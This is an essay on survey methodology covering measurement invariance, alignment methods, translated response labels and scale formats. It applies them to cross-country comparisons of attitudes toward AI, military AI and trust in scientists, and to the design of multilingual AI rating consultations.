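| Level of invariance | What is equal across countries | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements measure which attitude | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The same, plus the loadings | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The same, plus the intercepts | Countries' average attitudes |

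Suppose people in countries A and B have the same average attitude, set at 0, and rate four statements in favor of AI from 1 to 7. All the loadings are 1 and all the intercepts are 4, except that the fourth statement has an intercept of 5.2 in B, perhaps because its translation sounds milder. The average answers are then 4 for every statement in A, and 4, 4, 4 and 5.2 in B. Averaging the four statements gives 4.0 for A and 4.3 for B, although the average attitudes are the same. The test can detect this because a real difference of 0.3 would have raised all four of B's averages to 4.3.

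Unequal loadings cause a different problem. If people in B associated the fourth statement with something other than AI, its loading there might be only 0.2. The index would then measure the attitude less well in B, making the attitude seem less closely related to age, or to anything else, than it is.

*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance, usually considered enough for comparing averages, is not always enough when the answers are ordered categories. Strict invariance also requires the errors to have equal variance. To see why this can matter, suppose everyone in two countries has an attitude one point above the cut-point between "disagree" and "agree". If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the first country and 2 in the second, about 84% will agree in the first but only about 69% in the second.

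Comparing individuals across groups requires further conditions. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that two people from different groups can have the same score but different expected attitudes, unless the groups also have equal averages and equally reliable scores. If 80% of the variance in each country's scores reflects real differences in attitude, the best estimate of the attitude of someone who scores 70 is 68 in a country that averages 60, but 64 in a country that averages 40. Hierarchical models apply the same shrinkage toward the average.

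### What the test cannot detect

The test detects only differences that vary from statement to statement. If people in B add 0.3 to all four answers out of a habit of agreeing, their averages are all 4.3, and the model fits perfectly when the average attitude in B is set 0.3 higher. A test of scalar invariance can therefore miss acquiescence. Acquiescence is easier to detect if some statements oppose AI, as in the balanced questionnaires described earlier.

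A single question can't be tested this way. Each country supplies one average answer, which equals the intercept plus the loading times the average attitude, so any average attitude fits if the intercept is chosen to match. In the preprint *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed one World Values Survey question, on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, with 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples. General optimism about science and technology was among the leading predictors of a favorable answer in every sample, which suggests that the question has a similar core meaning in all of them. But the most favorable average came from a group of religious and traditional countries where optimism about science was not high. Flanders and Nungsari think people there approve of AI for different reasons. People there might also give more generous ratings in general, and one question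 can't rule that out.

People in different countries often don't rate the same AI responses. PRISM's participants, for example, rated replies to their own messages, so researchers could not compare intercepts and loadings for a common set of responses across countries.

### Deciding whether the model fits

Researchers fit the model at each level and check how much worse it fits than at the level before. In large surveys, a chi-square test rejects models for trivial errors, so most researchers rely on the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model fits than one that treats the statements as unrelated. Its maximum is 1, and values above 0.90 or 0.95 usually count as acceptable. By a common rule, invariance fails if the CFI falls by more than 0.010 from one level to the next. Researchers may also check the RMSEA, which measures misfit relative to the model's complexity,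 and the SRMR, which measures the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations. Lower values are better for both.

These cutoffs are conventions, and none is expressed in points on the rating scale. A researcher can't tell from a 0.015 fall in the CFI which statement caused it or how far that statement moved a country's average.

If scalar invariance fails, the researcher can try partial invariance, which lets some intercepts differ between countries and keeps the others equal. In the example, freeing the fourth statement's intercept in B leaves three statements for comparing the countries, and the false difference disappears. The result depends on which statements the researcher trusts. If she had trusted only the fourth, B would have come out 1.2 points higher, and the ratings of the other three statements would have seemed unusually low there. Choosing which statements to free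 also becomes hard to manage with dozens of countries.

Alignment, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014, automates that choice. It starts from the configural model, with every country's average attitude set to 0 and its spread to 1. It then looks for the averages and spreads that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across countries. Raising B's average attitude by α lowers each of its intercepts by α times the loading, so the model's predictions and fit stay the same.

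The result depends on how alignment adds up the remaining differences. Asparouhov and Muthén's standard version adds up roughly their square roots, which favors a few large differences over many small ones. In the example, if B's average is 0, one intercept differs by 1.2 and the total is √1.2, or about 1.1. If B's average is 0.3, three intercepts differ by 0.3 and one by 0.9, and the total is about 2.6. Alignment minimizes the total, so it correctly sets B's average to 0. If it added up squares instead, it would set the average to 0.3 and reproduce the false difference.

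The standard version works when most statements behave alike in most countries. If three of B's four intercepts were 1.2 too high, it would put B's average attitude at 1.2 and treat the one unbiased statement as the biased one. If all four were too high by the same amount, it would attribute the whole shift to B's average attitude and detect no bias.

### Military AI in nine countries

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes, and three were lethal, the most extreme being a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

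The team tested a model with one attitude behind all six answers and another with separate attitudes to lethal and non-lethal uses. The table shows the CFI at each level, with the change from the previous level in brackets.

| Level of invariance | One attitude | Two attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Metric | 0.980 (−0.002) | 0.986 (−0.001) |
| Scalar | 0.965 (−0.015) | 0.977 (−0.009) |
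| Strict | 0.940 (−0.025) | 0.958 (−0.018) |

Metric invariance held for both models. Scalar invariance failed for the one-attitude model and held for the two-attitude model, but this difference is fragile because the two attitudes correlated at 0.96 and the results fell just on either side of the cutoff. Jungherr and colleagues call the two-attitude result approximate scalar invariance and advise treating the country averages as approximate too.

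Several of their findings don't depend on those averages. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least supported use in every country, a result that requires comparing ratings only within each country. People who saw more benefits in AI also supported its military use more, and the model behind that result gives each country its own baseline. Their estimate that about 5% of the variation in support lies between countries is more vulnerable, because different intercepts could create or hide such variation.

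The order of the countries is even less certain. On the six-item index, China averaged 5.39, Taiwan 5.30, Spain 5.15, Italy 5.00, the United States 4.88 and Finland 4.79. A higher rating meant more support on all six questions, and five of the six had nearly equal standardized loadings, between 0.77 and 0.82. A general habit of giving high ratings would therefore look almost exactly like support for military AI, and the test would have had little chance of detecting it.

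The test also used only the 7,903 people who rated at least one use. The share who answered "cannot assess" for all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who rated none tended to be older, female and less educated, and to see fewer benefits in AI. The averages therefore describe a more selected group in France than in China, and no test of invariance would reveal this. For their main models, Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically.

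Another scale in the same survey had a more basic failure. Respondents rated how much they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different questions go together, was 0.70 overall but only 0.30 in China, where people gave China 6.17 on average and the United States 3.22. The average of the three answers hardly describes a single attitude there. Jungherr and colleagues also analyzed trust in each power separately and found patterns that the combined score had hidden. In four European countries, for example, people who trusted Russia less supported military AI more.

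### Trust in scientists and political attitudes

*Beyond Killer Robots* leaves open how much a failed test changes the comparison between countries. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, studied this by re-analyzing a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The survey measured trust in scientists with 12 questions, three each on competence, integrity, benevolence and openness.

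Metric invariance held, with the CFI falling by 0.006, but scalar invariance failed, with the CFI falling by a further 0.029. The changes in RMSEA and SRMR at the scalar level were within Yang and Ma's limits, so of the three indices, only the CFI indicated failure. A model with partial invariance did not converge. Yang and Ma then tried alignment, and accepted the result for a group of questions only if fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts still differed and a separate measure of the alignment's success exceeded 0.90. In their main analysis, only benevolence and openness qualified. Competence also qualified when they left out the survey weights, which correct for unrepresentative samples.

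They compared three sets of country rankings.

| Rankings compared | Countries that changed rank | Median change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 questions and the six retained ones, unaligned | 62 of 68 | 3 places | 15 places |
| All 12 questions and the six retained ones, aligned | 62 of 68 | 3 places | 15 places |
| The six retained questions, unaligned and aligned | 36 of 68 | 1 place | 11 places |

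Most of the changes in country rank came from dropping competence and integrity, and alignment added little. The overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.971 between the original and aligned scores. When 68 countries have similar averages, small changes in score will move many of them by a few places.

Alignment may have had a small effect partly because of how Yang and Ma applied it. They added up squared differences because the standard version can make their measure of success misleading. But with squared differences, one odd intercept tends to shift the country's average, so the aligned and unaligned scores should be close, as in the example of A and B.

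The choice of questions also affected a finding about populism. In the original study, people with more populist attitudes toward science trusted scientists less, but this association was no longer significant with the aligned scores. The association differed significantly between the 12-question score and both six-question scores, but not between the aligned and unaligned six-question scores. The change again came mainly from narrowing the measure of trust to benevolence and openness.

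In *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) combined 1,299 questions from many surveys to place 1.14 million people on four political dimensions. They could not fully test whether each question works the same way everywhere, so they assumed it does, though they acknowledge that this is not exactly true. As a rough check, they refitted their model separately in five world regions and compared the questions' discriminations, which play the role of loadings. The typical correlation between regions was 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment, 0.57 for economic views and only 0.28 for social liberalism. They could not check the fourth dimension, democratic commitment, because too few of its questions appeared in all five regions.

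They conclude that their results on social liberalism rank countries but don't give the exact distances between them, while those on anti-elite sentiment can support exact comparisons. The second conclusion seems too strong, because similar discriminations are evidence for something like metric invariance, and comparing averages also requires the questions to be equally easy to agree with in every region.

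As a second check, Ibrahim and colleagues compared survey programs that had covered the same countries. Estimates for the same population differed by up to 0.7 standard deviations between programs, but usually by only 0.05 to 0.11 between successive rounds of one program. Differences in sampling and timing explain some of the gap between programs. Anyone who combines AI consultations that used different questions should expect similar gaps, which could easily be mistaken for differences between countries.

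### Whether invariance is required

Full scalar invariance often fails in surveys of many countries, and researchers disagree about what this implies. In *Non-invariance?* (2023), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue that the problem is overstated. They attribute much non-invariance to scales having fixed ends, which limits how strongly answers can correlate. If half the people in one country agree with each of two yes-or-no statements, the correlation between their answers can be as high as 1. If 90% of people in another country agree with one of the statements and half agree with the other, the correlation can't exceed 0.33, however they understand the statements. Countries with different averages will therefore tend to fail the test even if the statements mean the same in all of them.

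Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically incorrect. They dispute the claim about correlations near the end of a scale. A model with cut-points, like those described earlier for ordinal data, can in principle allow for crowding in the top category. Even if the crowding is purely arithmetic, it still distorts averages, because people who would have chosen a higher rating cannot.

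The two sides also disagree about what an index is. In a reflective measure, one attitude causes all the answers, so the answers should be correlated. In a formative measure, the researcher defines the index as the sum of its parts, much as a price index combines the prices of bread and rent, and the parts need not be correlated. Welzel and colleagues treat measures of values as formative. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical justification for this and ignores how hard formative measures are to validate.

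Welzel and colleagues would judge an index mainly by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a reply on a critic's website, Welzel (2016) complained that researchers discard measures with strong "external linkages" because the items lack internal coherence. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, share some of the concern about relying narrowly on one statistical tool but reject the proposed alternative. Suppose five countries' true averages rise evenly with wealth from 3 to 5, and a bias that also rises evenly with wealth adds from 0 to 0.8 points. The index still correlates perfectly with wealth, but it overstates the gap between the richest and poorest countries by 40%. In a rejoinder, *Against the mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues maintain that the standard tests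 are inconclusive when countries' averages differ.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, go further and argue that meaningful comparison doesn't require invariance at all. When invariance fails, they argue, researchers have to choose what they mean by a comparison, and there is no statistical reason to prefer partial invariance to alignment or other methods. In the example of A and B, B leads by 0.3 if the attitude is defined as the average of all four statements, but the two are tied if the fourth statement is treated as a mistake, and researchers can't choose between these definitions from the ratings alone.

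For consultations on AI, Robitzsch and Lüdtke's position seems the most useful, because it requires organizers to say what their index is meant to represent. The test is still useful, since a failed test shows that the choice of definition matters. But their position doesn't protect against a response habit that raises every answer in a country, which would distort the comparison under any of these definitions.

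### What to change before pooling AI ratings

If a test fails, the organizers should first find out which statements or responses caused the failure. The cause may be a faulty translation or a real disagreement. Suppose people in country B like AI assistants no more than people in country A, but feel much more strongly that an assistant should refuse to discuss religion. This difference would appear as non-invariance in a factor model, although it is what a consultation is meant to find out. Correcting the intercept would remove the difference, so the organizers should report that statement separately instead of averaging it into a general score.

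Which data the organizers can still pool depends on the level at which the test failed. If the statements don't form the same attitude in every country, there is no common index to average. If the loadings differ, a one-point difference on the index can mean different things in different countries, so they shouldn't compare across countries how strongly the index relates to age or education. If only the intercepts differ, those comparisons remain possible, but ranking countries by their averages or applying one cutoff everywhere is risky. Standardizing within each country would only remove the differences between country averages and leave the faulty statement in the index.

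An invariance test would probably miss a habit of rating everything higher, but training a reward model on pairwise comparisons removes its effect. It doesn't remove a shift that affects a single response. If a poor translation makes one response sound better in one country, people there will prefer it more often. Choice experiments have the same strength and weakness. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, used one to measure how 829 people in four countries weigh 11 ethical principles for AI. This avoids comparing rating levels, but a principle such as "solidarity" still has to mean the same thing in Germany and China.

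Organizers can also work out how large an error would have to be to change their conclusion. If two of six statements are rated half a point too high in one country, its index is too high by about 0.17. An error of that size couldn't reverse the 0.60-point gap between China and Finland on military AI, but it would account for most of the 0.27-point gap between Spain and the United States. If people in one country rated every statement half a point too high, its index would be too high by half a point, enough to reverse the order of Spain and the United States and to explain most of the gap between China and Finland.

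A consultation would need people in every country to rate several of the same AI responses, as well as any replies to their own messages, to run such tests. It would also need calibration questions to distinguish real approval from a habit of rating generously.

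## Whether translated scale labels mean the same

A test of scalar invariance can miss a badly translated label, such as the one for "strongly agree", because the label distorts the answers to every question that uses the scale, while a badly translated statement distorts the answers to only one. Even a label that is correct by the dictionary can express stronger agreement than the original or sound slightly odd to native speakers, and either can change how many people choose it.

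### The same scale in 12 languages

*The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response* (Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner, 2013) analyzed a European consumer survey of 13,520 people in 12 languages. A translation agency had translated the labels of a seven-point agreement scale and checked them by translating them back into the original language. Respondents rated 16 statements on unrelated topics.

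The table shows six of the languages. The third column gives the number of Google hits for the two end labels per 1,000 hits for plain "agree" and "disagree". The last column gives the number of answers in the two end categories per 100 in the categories next to them.

| Language and country | Label for the top category | Hits for end labels | End answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, France | tout à fait d'accord | 712 | 87 |
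| Polish, Poland | zdecydowanie zgadzam się | 6 | 68 |
| German, Germany | vollkommen einverstanden | 121 | 61 |
| English, UK | strongly agree | 6 | 44 |
| Dutch, Netherlands | volledig eens | 2 | 36 |
| Slovak, Slovakia | veľmi súhlasím | 1 | 30 |

The German and Dutch labels both literally mean "completely agree", but Germans chose the end categories far more often. Country alone doesn't explain such gaps. In Belgium, French speakers gave 68 end answers per 100 and Dutch speakers 44, although the two communities may also differ in culture.

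Weijters and colleagues think that people choose a label more readily when it is a common phrase, because familiar phrases are easier to process and therefore seem truer. Across 17 combinations of language and country, the relative number of search hits for the end labels correlated with the use of those categories at 0.68. This evidence is weaker than it looks because several of the 17 share a language. Averaging those leaves 12 data points and a correlation of about 0.6, which falls to about 0.4 without Slovak. Hit counts are also a crude measure of familiarity. The Dutch word for "agree", *eens*, also means "once", so it gets many irrelevant hits that make the end label look rare by comparison. But in a pilot study by the same team, Dutch speakers had rated the end label, *volledig eens*, among the most familiar, at 8.6 out of 10.

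Their experiment within a single language is more convincing. They randomly assigned 218 Dutch speakers to scales that differed only in whether the end labels meant "strongly" or "completely" agree and disagree. Most participants found "completely" both stronger and more familiar. Participants gave an average of 4.4 end answers out of 16 with "completely" and 3.1 with "strongly", whereas they should have given fewer with "completely" if strength had mattered most.

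The choice of label also changed how strongly an opinion seemed to vary with age. Agreement with a statement about avoiding food high in cholesterol rose with age, and it rose about twice as steeply when the label used "completely". A researcher who used a different label in each of two countries might have concluded that age matters more in one of them.

In a second experiment, with 982 people, Weijters and colleagues varied the labels at the ends of the scale in English and French. People in France gave an average of 2.0 end answers when the label was *fortement d'accord*, the literal translation of "strongly agree", and 3.4 when it was the more idiomatic *tout à fait d'accord*. Americans who saw "strongly agree" gave 2.1. The French would therefore seem more extreme than Americans with the idiomatic translation, but about the same with the literal one. However, each of these averages comes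 from only about 33 people, and the familiarity of the label explained only 14% of the variation among the experiment's 30 averages. In French-speaking Canada, people gave fewer end answers with the most familiar label than with most of the others.

### Rating the labels themselves

Researchers can also ask people how strong each label is. Smith (2004), in *Methods for Assessing and Calibrating Response Scales Across Countries and Languages*, reports a project with Peter Mohler, Janet Harkness and Noriko Onodera in which people rated each phrase from 0 (complete disagreement) to 20 (complete agreement). The samples were 117 Americans, 221 Germans and, some years later, 405 Japanese.

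Smith illustrates why a label's strength matters with two imaginary populations that hold identical opinions. The first answers on a scale whose top label is "completely agree", and 15% choose it. The second answers in its own language, with a top label that a translator thinks is equivalent but is closer to "strongly agree", and 30% choose it. Counting both ends of the scale, 17.5% of the first population and 40% of the second seem to hold extreme views. Their averages differ by only 0.1 on a five-point scale because the extra extreme answers on the two sides partly cancel out, which wouldn't happen if most people were on the same side.

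The real results were closer than that. The American and German ratings of the agreement phrases correlated at about 0.99, but plain "agree" averaged 16.1 out of 20 and its German counterpart, *stimme zu*, about 17.5. *Respondents' ratings of expressions from response scales* (Mohler, Smith and Harkness, 1998) gives 19.05 for *stimme zu*, but that must be a mistake if the paper's median of 18 is right, because the average could then be at most 19. The same table lists "disagree" at 3.5 in English and 2.4 in German.

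The Japanese labels differed from the English ones more than the German labels did. Two bilingual translators, working separately on about 50 phrases, produced the same Japanese translation only once. For 9 of the 28 agreement phrases, the average Japanese and American ratings were at least a point apart, compared with 6 for German. The strongest Japanese labels were consistently milder than the strongest English ones.

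Such ratings are imperfect because people may also use the numbers from 0 to 20 differently. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge this and mention lucky numbers and school grades as possible causes. (In German schools, for example, 1 is the best grade.) But at least some of the words must differ in strength, because a general German habit of choosing extreme numbers can't explain the whole pattern. That habit would have pushed all the agreement phrases toward 20, but Germans rated their counterparts of "agree a lot", "very much agree" and "moderately agree" lower than Americans rated the English phrases.

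A second weakness is that people may read a label differently when it is part of a scale. When Smith's team presented seven phrases in order, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor of", 72% of Americans gave each phrase a higher number than the one before. When the phrases were mixed up, only 37% gave ratings consistent with the original order. On a real questionnaire, a label's position may therefore partly make up for differences in its wording.

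The ratings also cast doubt on the usual codes of 1 to 5, which space the labels evenly. Americans placed the five standard labels, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", at 18.8, 16.0, 9.9, 3.5 and 1.5, so the step from "neither" to "agree" was more than twice as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Smith rescored 34 survey questions with these values and found that the correlations between answers hardly changed. That is reassuring for research within one country, but he didn't test whether the rescoring changes comparisons of country averages.

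### Giving bilinguals one language or the other

If researchers randomly assign bilingual people to questionnaires in two languages, the two groups should hold the same opinions on average, so any systematic difference in their answers comes from the language. The labels could cause that difference, but so could the wording of the statements or the act of using a second language. Bilinguals may also read a label differently from people who speak only one language.

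De Langhe, Puntoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Anchor Contraction Effect in International Marketing Research*, tested whether people report stronger emotions on scales in a second language. They reasoned that words such as "happy" evoke more personal memories, and so more feeling, in a person's native language. In a second language, "very happy" would seem milder, so people would rate an ordinary pleasure closer to it.

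In one study, 120 people in Brussels who spoke Dutch, French and English tasted a chocolate. They rated their emotional reactions from 1 to 7 in either Dutch or French, and each language was native for about half of them. This design helps separate the effect of using a second language from differences in translation, because a French label that was simply weaker than its Dutch counterpart would raise the ratings of native and non-native French speakers alike. The average rating was 3.36 in the second language and 3.02 in the native one, a difference that was only just statistically significant. About half of the difference came from one of the five questions, on how "emotional" the taste was.

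The second experiment had a clearer result. After watching a short animated film without text, 61 Dutch students rated the emotions in it from 0 to 6. Those who used English scales gave an average rating of 3.95, while those who used Dutch scales gave 3.43. The gap was similar for positive and negative emotions.

Other researchers did not find the effect. In *Interpreting foreign smiles*, Spanish speakers judged how happy or sad faces looked, half of them in Spanish and half in English. The language did not affect their judgments, but the type of scale did.

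By contrast, Harzing's 26-country study found that people give more middle answers in English than in their native language. Among those who answered in English, people who knew it better gave more extreme answers. *Challenges in International Survey Research* (2013) describes another project that measured the effect of questionnaire language, using MBA classes in 22 countries. Harzing and her colleagues have also warned that using English can hide real differences between countries, either because people adapt to the culture they associate with English or because they lack confidence in their English.

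These findings may be compatible. Weijters and colleagues note that the effect found by de Langhe's team applies only to emotional reactions. People who learned English at school are probably less familiar with the phrase "strongly agree", so they may choose it less often when rating ordinary statements. Ratings of AI responses could show either effect, because labels such as "Terrible" and "Perfect" express some feeling, but judging whether an answer is accurate is hardly emotional.

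An experiment of this kind has to be fairly large to help correct country averages. Researchers need about 390 people in each language group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

### Checking labels before the consultation starts

The usual safeguard is team translation followed by a pretest with people from the target population. Several translators work separately, then settle their differences together. Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016), in *Assessment*, distinguish between checking the quality of a translation and checking how the translated question performs, and recommend doing both. Back-translation only checks the quality of the translation. *Fortement d'accord* would translate back into "strongly agree" even if French people never say it.

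Weijters and colleagues suggest an easy additional check. For each candidate label, the organizers divide the number of search hits for the full phrase by the number for plain "agree", take the logarithm, and choose labels with similar values across languages. As the Dutch example shows, they should first make sure that the plain word has no other common meaning.

Translating a quality scale can also change what its ratings mean. *Examining Translation and Respondents' Use of Response Scales in 3MC Surveys* compares two scales that people use to rate their own health, one from "excellent" to "poor" and the other from "very good" to "very poor". "Good" is the middle answer on the first scale but the second best on the other. If a translator can't find separate words for "excellent" and "very good" and switches to the second scale, a 3 no longer means "good".

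Labeling only the ends of a numeric scale leaves fewer words to translate, but Smith left open whether it makes answers more comparable. It can't be a complete solution, because the scales in the chocolate experiment were numeric and labeled only at the ends. Organizers could test it by randomly giving participants in each country either a fully labeled scale or one labeled only at the ends. If the gap between countries changes with the format, part of it comes from the format or the wording. Pictures need checking too. For *Scaling the smileys* (2020), researchers asked people in six countries to describe smiley faces and place them on a scale from 0 to 100, much as Smith's team had done with words.

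*Agreement Answer Scale Design for Multilingual Surveys* (Villar, 2009) compared original questionnaires with their translations in two established surveys, the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey, and found that features of the labels differed across languages and countries. Flanders and Nungsari analyzed a question from a later round of the World Values Survey, on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Anyone comparing country averages on that question should look at the translated labels first. It is unclear how many of the multilingual AI consultations and evaluations of 2025 and 2026 checked their rating labels in any of these ways. Organizers could make this easy to judge by publishing every label in every language and how they chose and tested it.

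### What an adjustment can recover

Standardizing ratings within each language removes a label shift that all its speakers share, but it also removes any real difference in average opinion, as standardizing by country does. Suppose familiar end labels in French push every answer on a five-point scale 25% further from the midpoint of 3 than the English labels do. English speakers' opinion of a proposal is 0.8 points above the midpoint on average, so their average rating is 3.8. French speakers' opinion is 1.2 points above it, which the labels stretch to 1.5, so their average rating is 4.5. Standardizing removes the whole 0.7-point gap, although only 0.3 points of it come from the labels and the other 0.4 are a real difference in opinion.

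Dividing the French speakers' distances from the midpoint by 1.25 would give an average of 4.2 and preserve the real difference. But the researcher has to estimate the 1.25 from something other than the ratings of the proposal, such as answers to many unrelated statements on the same scale. *The calibrated sigma method*, by Weijters, Baumgartner and Geuens, proposes a correction for differences in how groups use answer categories that are unrelated to what the questions ask. A researcher can apply such a correction without knowing whether a label or a response style caused the difference, but it would go wrong if speakers of one language really held stronger opinions on most of the unrelated topics.

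Comparing one person's ratings with each other is safer than comparing ratings between people, although a translated label can still create ties. If the translation of "strongly agree" sounds odd to a participant, she may answer "agree" to two statements that she would otherwise have rated differently.

An English-only consultation, such as PRISM, avoids translation but leaves out everyone who doesn't read English well. In many countries, the participants will be younger and more educated than the rest of the population. How they use the scale may also depend on how well they know English, as in Harzing's study, and English skills vary between countries. Standardizing by language can't correct for that, because everyone answered in English. Organizers could at least ask participants how well they know English and check whether the differences between countries persist among people with similar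 skills.

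## Experiments on the format of the scale

Even with well-translated labels, organizers have to decide how many answers to offer, how many to label, and whether to ask for ratings at all. Researchers have run experiments on these questions, but they measure success differently. Some count extreme answers, some check whether a second group of raters gives the same results, and others test how well the answers predict people's choices. A format can do well on one measure and badly on another. Few of the experiments compared countries.

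### Points, midpoints and labels

Hui and Triandis (1989), in *Effects of Culture and Response Format on Extreme Response Style*, gave Hispanic and non-Hispanic participants a questionnaire with either 5-point or 10-point scales. Hispanic participants chose the ends of the 5-point scales more often, but the difference disappeared on the 10-point scales. Rocereto, Puzakova and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Response Formats on Extreme Response Style*, compared extreme responding in a collectivist and an individualist sample. They report that the gap between the samples disappeared when participants placed their answers between two opposite adjectives instead of using a Likert scale.

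Even if two groups give equal numbers of extreme answers, their averages may not be comparable. Suppose both groups have the same opinion of a reply, but one rates it 8 out of 10 and the other rates it 9. If a 5-point scale merges each pair of neighboring points, the first group gives a 4 and the second a 5, so only the second looks extreme. On the 10-point scale, neither group uses the end, but the second still rates the reply a point higher.

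Researchers don't agree on the best number of points for a rating scale. DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, drew on 88 publications and found mixed results, although most of the evidence favored more than two points. The best number seems to depend on the question. Malhotra and Krosnick found that scales running between opposites, such as dislike to like, gave more accurate answers with seven points than with three, five or nine. Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2014), in *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree–Disagree Scales*, recommend five categories for agree–disagree scales because seven or eleven gave worse data.

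A midpoint changes the results more predictably. A World Bank blog post, citing earlier research, reports that between 6% and 23% of respondents choose a middle option when one is added, mostly people who would otherwise have agreed or disagreed weakly. A consultation that reports the percentage of people who agree with a rule will therefore get a lower figure if it offers a midpoint. According to the studies DeCastellarnau reviewed, a midpoint also reduces extreme responding but increases acquiescence.

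Labeling every point instead of only the ends has the same two effects on response styles. Most studies also found that it makes answers more reliable, although a few found the opposite. In an international consultation, this gain has to be weighed against the risk of mistranslating the additional labels.

Replacing a row of buttons with a slider seems to make little difference to data quality, according to DeCastellarnau. The marker's starting position may matter more, since one study found more skipped questions and stronger response styles when the marker started in the middle or on the right than when it started on the left. People answering on long numeric scales also tend to round to multiples of five. If a developer counts only differences of more than 5 points as preferences, a participant who rounds has to rate two responses at least 10 points apart for the difference to count.

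### Agreement or a direct answer

A participant who disagrees that a reply was "fairly detailed" may have found it thin or extremely detailed. An item-specific question avoids this ambiguity by asking how detailed the reply was, with answers from "not at all" to "extremely". It also gives participants no statement to agree with out of habit.

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, tested the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey. Everyone answered three questions on a topic in one format. Random subgroups then answered them again in different formats, usually about an hour later. With all variables except the error standardized, the model behind the analysis is

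answer = h × T + error

T = v × opinion + m × method.

T is the stable part of the answer, and "method" is a person's habitual way of using that format. Saris and colleagues call h² the reliability and v² the validity. They call the product of the two the quality, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the opinion itself. The table gives the range of average quality across the questions and versions of each format.

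| Topic | Countries | Item-specific | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' behavior (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| One's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to allow | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

The statements about jobs used a scale from "not at all true" to "very true", and the others used an agreement scale. Belgium was an exception, where the statements about jobs did better than the item-specific questions. The table also leaves out a question on whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, which had low quality in both formats, probably because patients can't know the answer.

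Low quality makes relationships look weaker than they are, and can do so by different amounts in different countries. For the first question on how many immigrants to allow, the 5-point agreement scale had a quality of 0.19 in the Netherlands and 0.61 in Bulgaria. If people's opinions correlated with age at 0.5 in both countries, their answers would correlate with age at 0.22 in the Netherlands and 0.39 in Bulgaria. With the item-specific question, the correlation would be about 0.47 in both.

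The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. The same item-specific question about immigrants had a quality of 0.85 to 0.89 in the main questionnaire but 0.76 to 0.77 when people answered it again later, so its position or the statistical model accounts for part of the advantage. In the item-specific version, people also chose whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, while in the agreement version they responded to a statement that it should allow "more". Someone who thinks the country already admits enough could answer "some" to the first and disagree with the second.

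The experiments also show that balancing a questionnaire with statements on both sides of an issue can lower the quality of its measurements. Statements that doctors "rarely" do something had only about half the quality of statements that they "usually" do it. Saris and colleagues therefore prefer item-specific questions to balancing. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study has also adopted item-specific questions. PRISM's slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" is already item-specific, but the agree–disagree statements in its opening survey are not. Making those item-specific would reduce acquiescence, but participants could still rate generously, and the quality figures wouldn't reveal generosity shared by everyone in a country.

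### Individual preferences and group rankings

The best format for learning what one person prefers may not be the best for ranking responses by a group's preferences. In *Simple Surveys* (Sengupta, Srebro and Evans, 2019), online workers judged 100 street views for safety, 100 artworks for appeal or 100 animated animal images for humor. Each worker used one of four formats: a yes-or-no question, a 5-point scale, a slider, or a choice between two items. Between 46 and 50 people used each format for each topic.

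Participants who rated items gave 80 ratings and then made 20 pairwise choices. Sengupta and colleagues used the ratings to predict the choices, estimating missing ratings from those of people with similar tastes. The pairwise group made 100 choices, and the researchers used 80 of them to predict the other 20.

| Format | Predicting one person's choices | Predicting the group's choices |
|---|---|---|
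| Yes or no | Worst | Among the best |
| 5-point scale | In between | In between |
| Slider | Best | Among the best |
| Pairwise choice | In between | Worst |

The slider took 40% to 80% longer per question than the other formats. For the animal images, where it did best, it predicted individual choices with an error of 15%.

If a person finds two images funny, her yes-or-no answers can't show which one she prefers. But if 60% of people find one image funny and 80% find the other funny, the group's order is clear. This works because people have different standards for "funny". If they all had the same standard and taste, everyone would say yes to both images, and the percentages would be the same. The percentages also depend on how strict people are, so they are a better guide to the order of responses within a country than to differences between countries.

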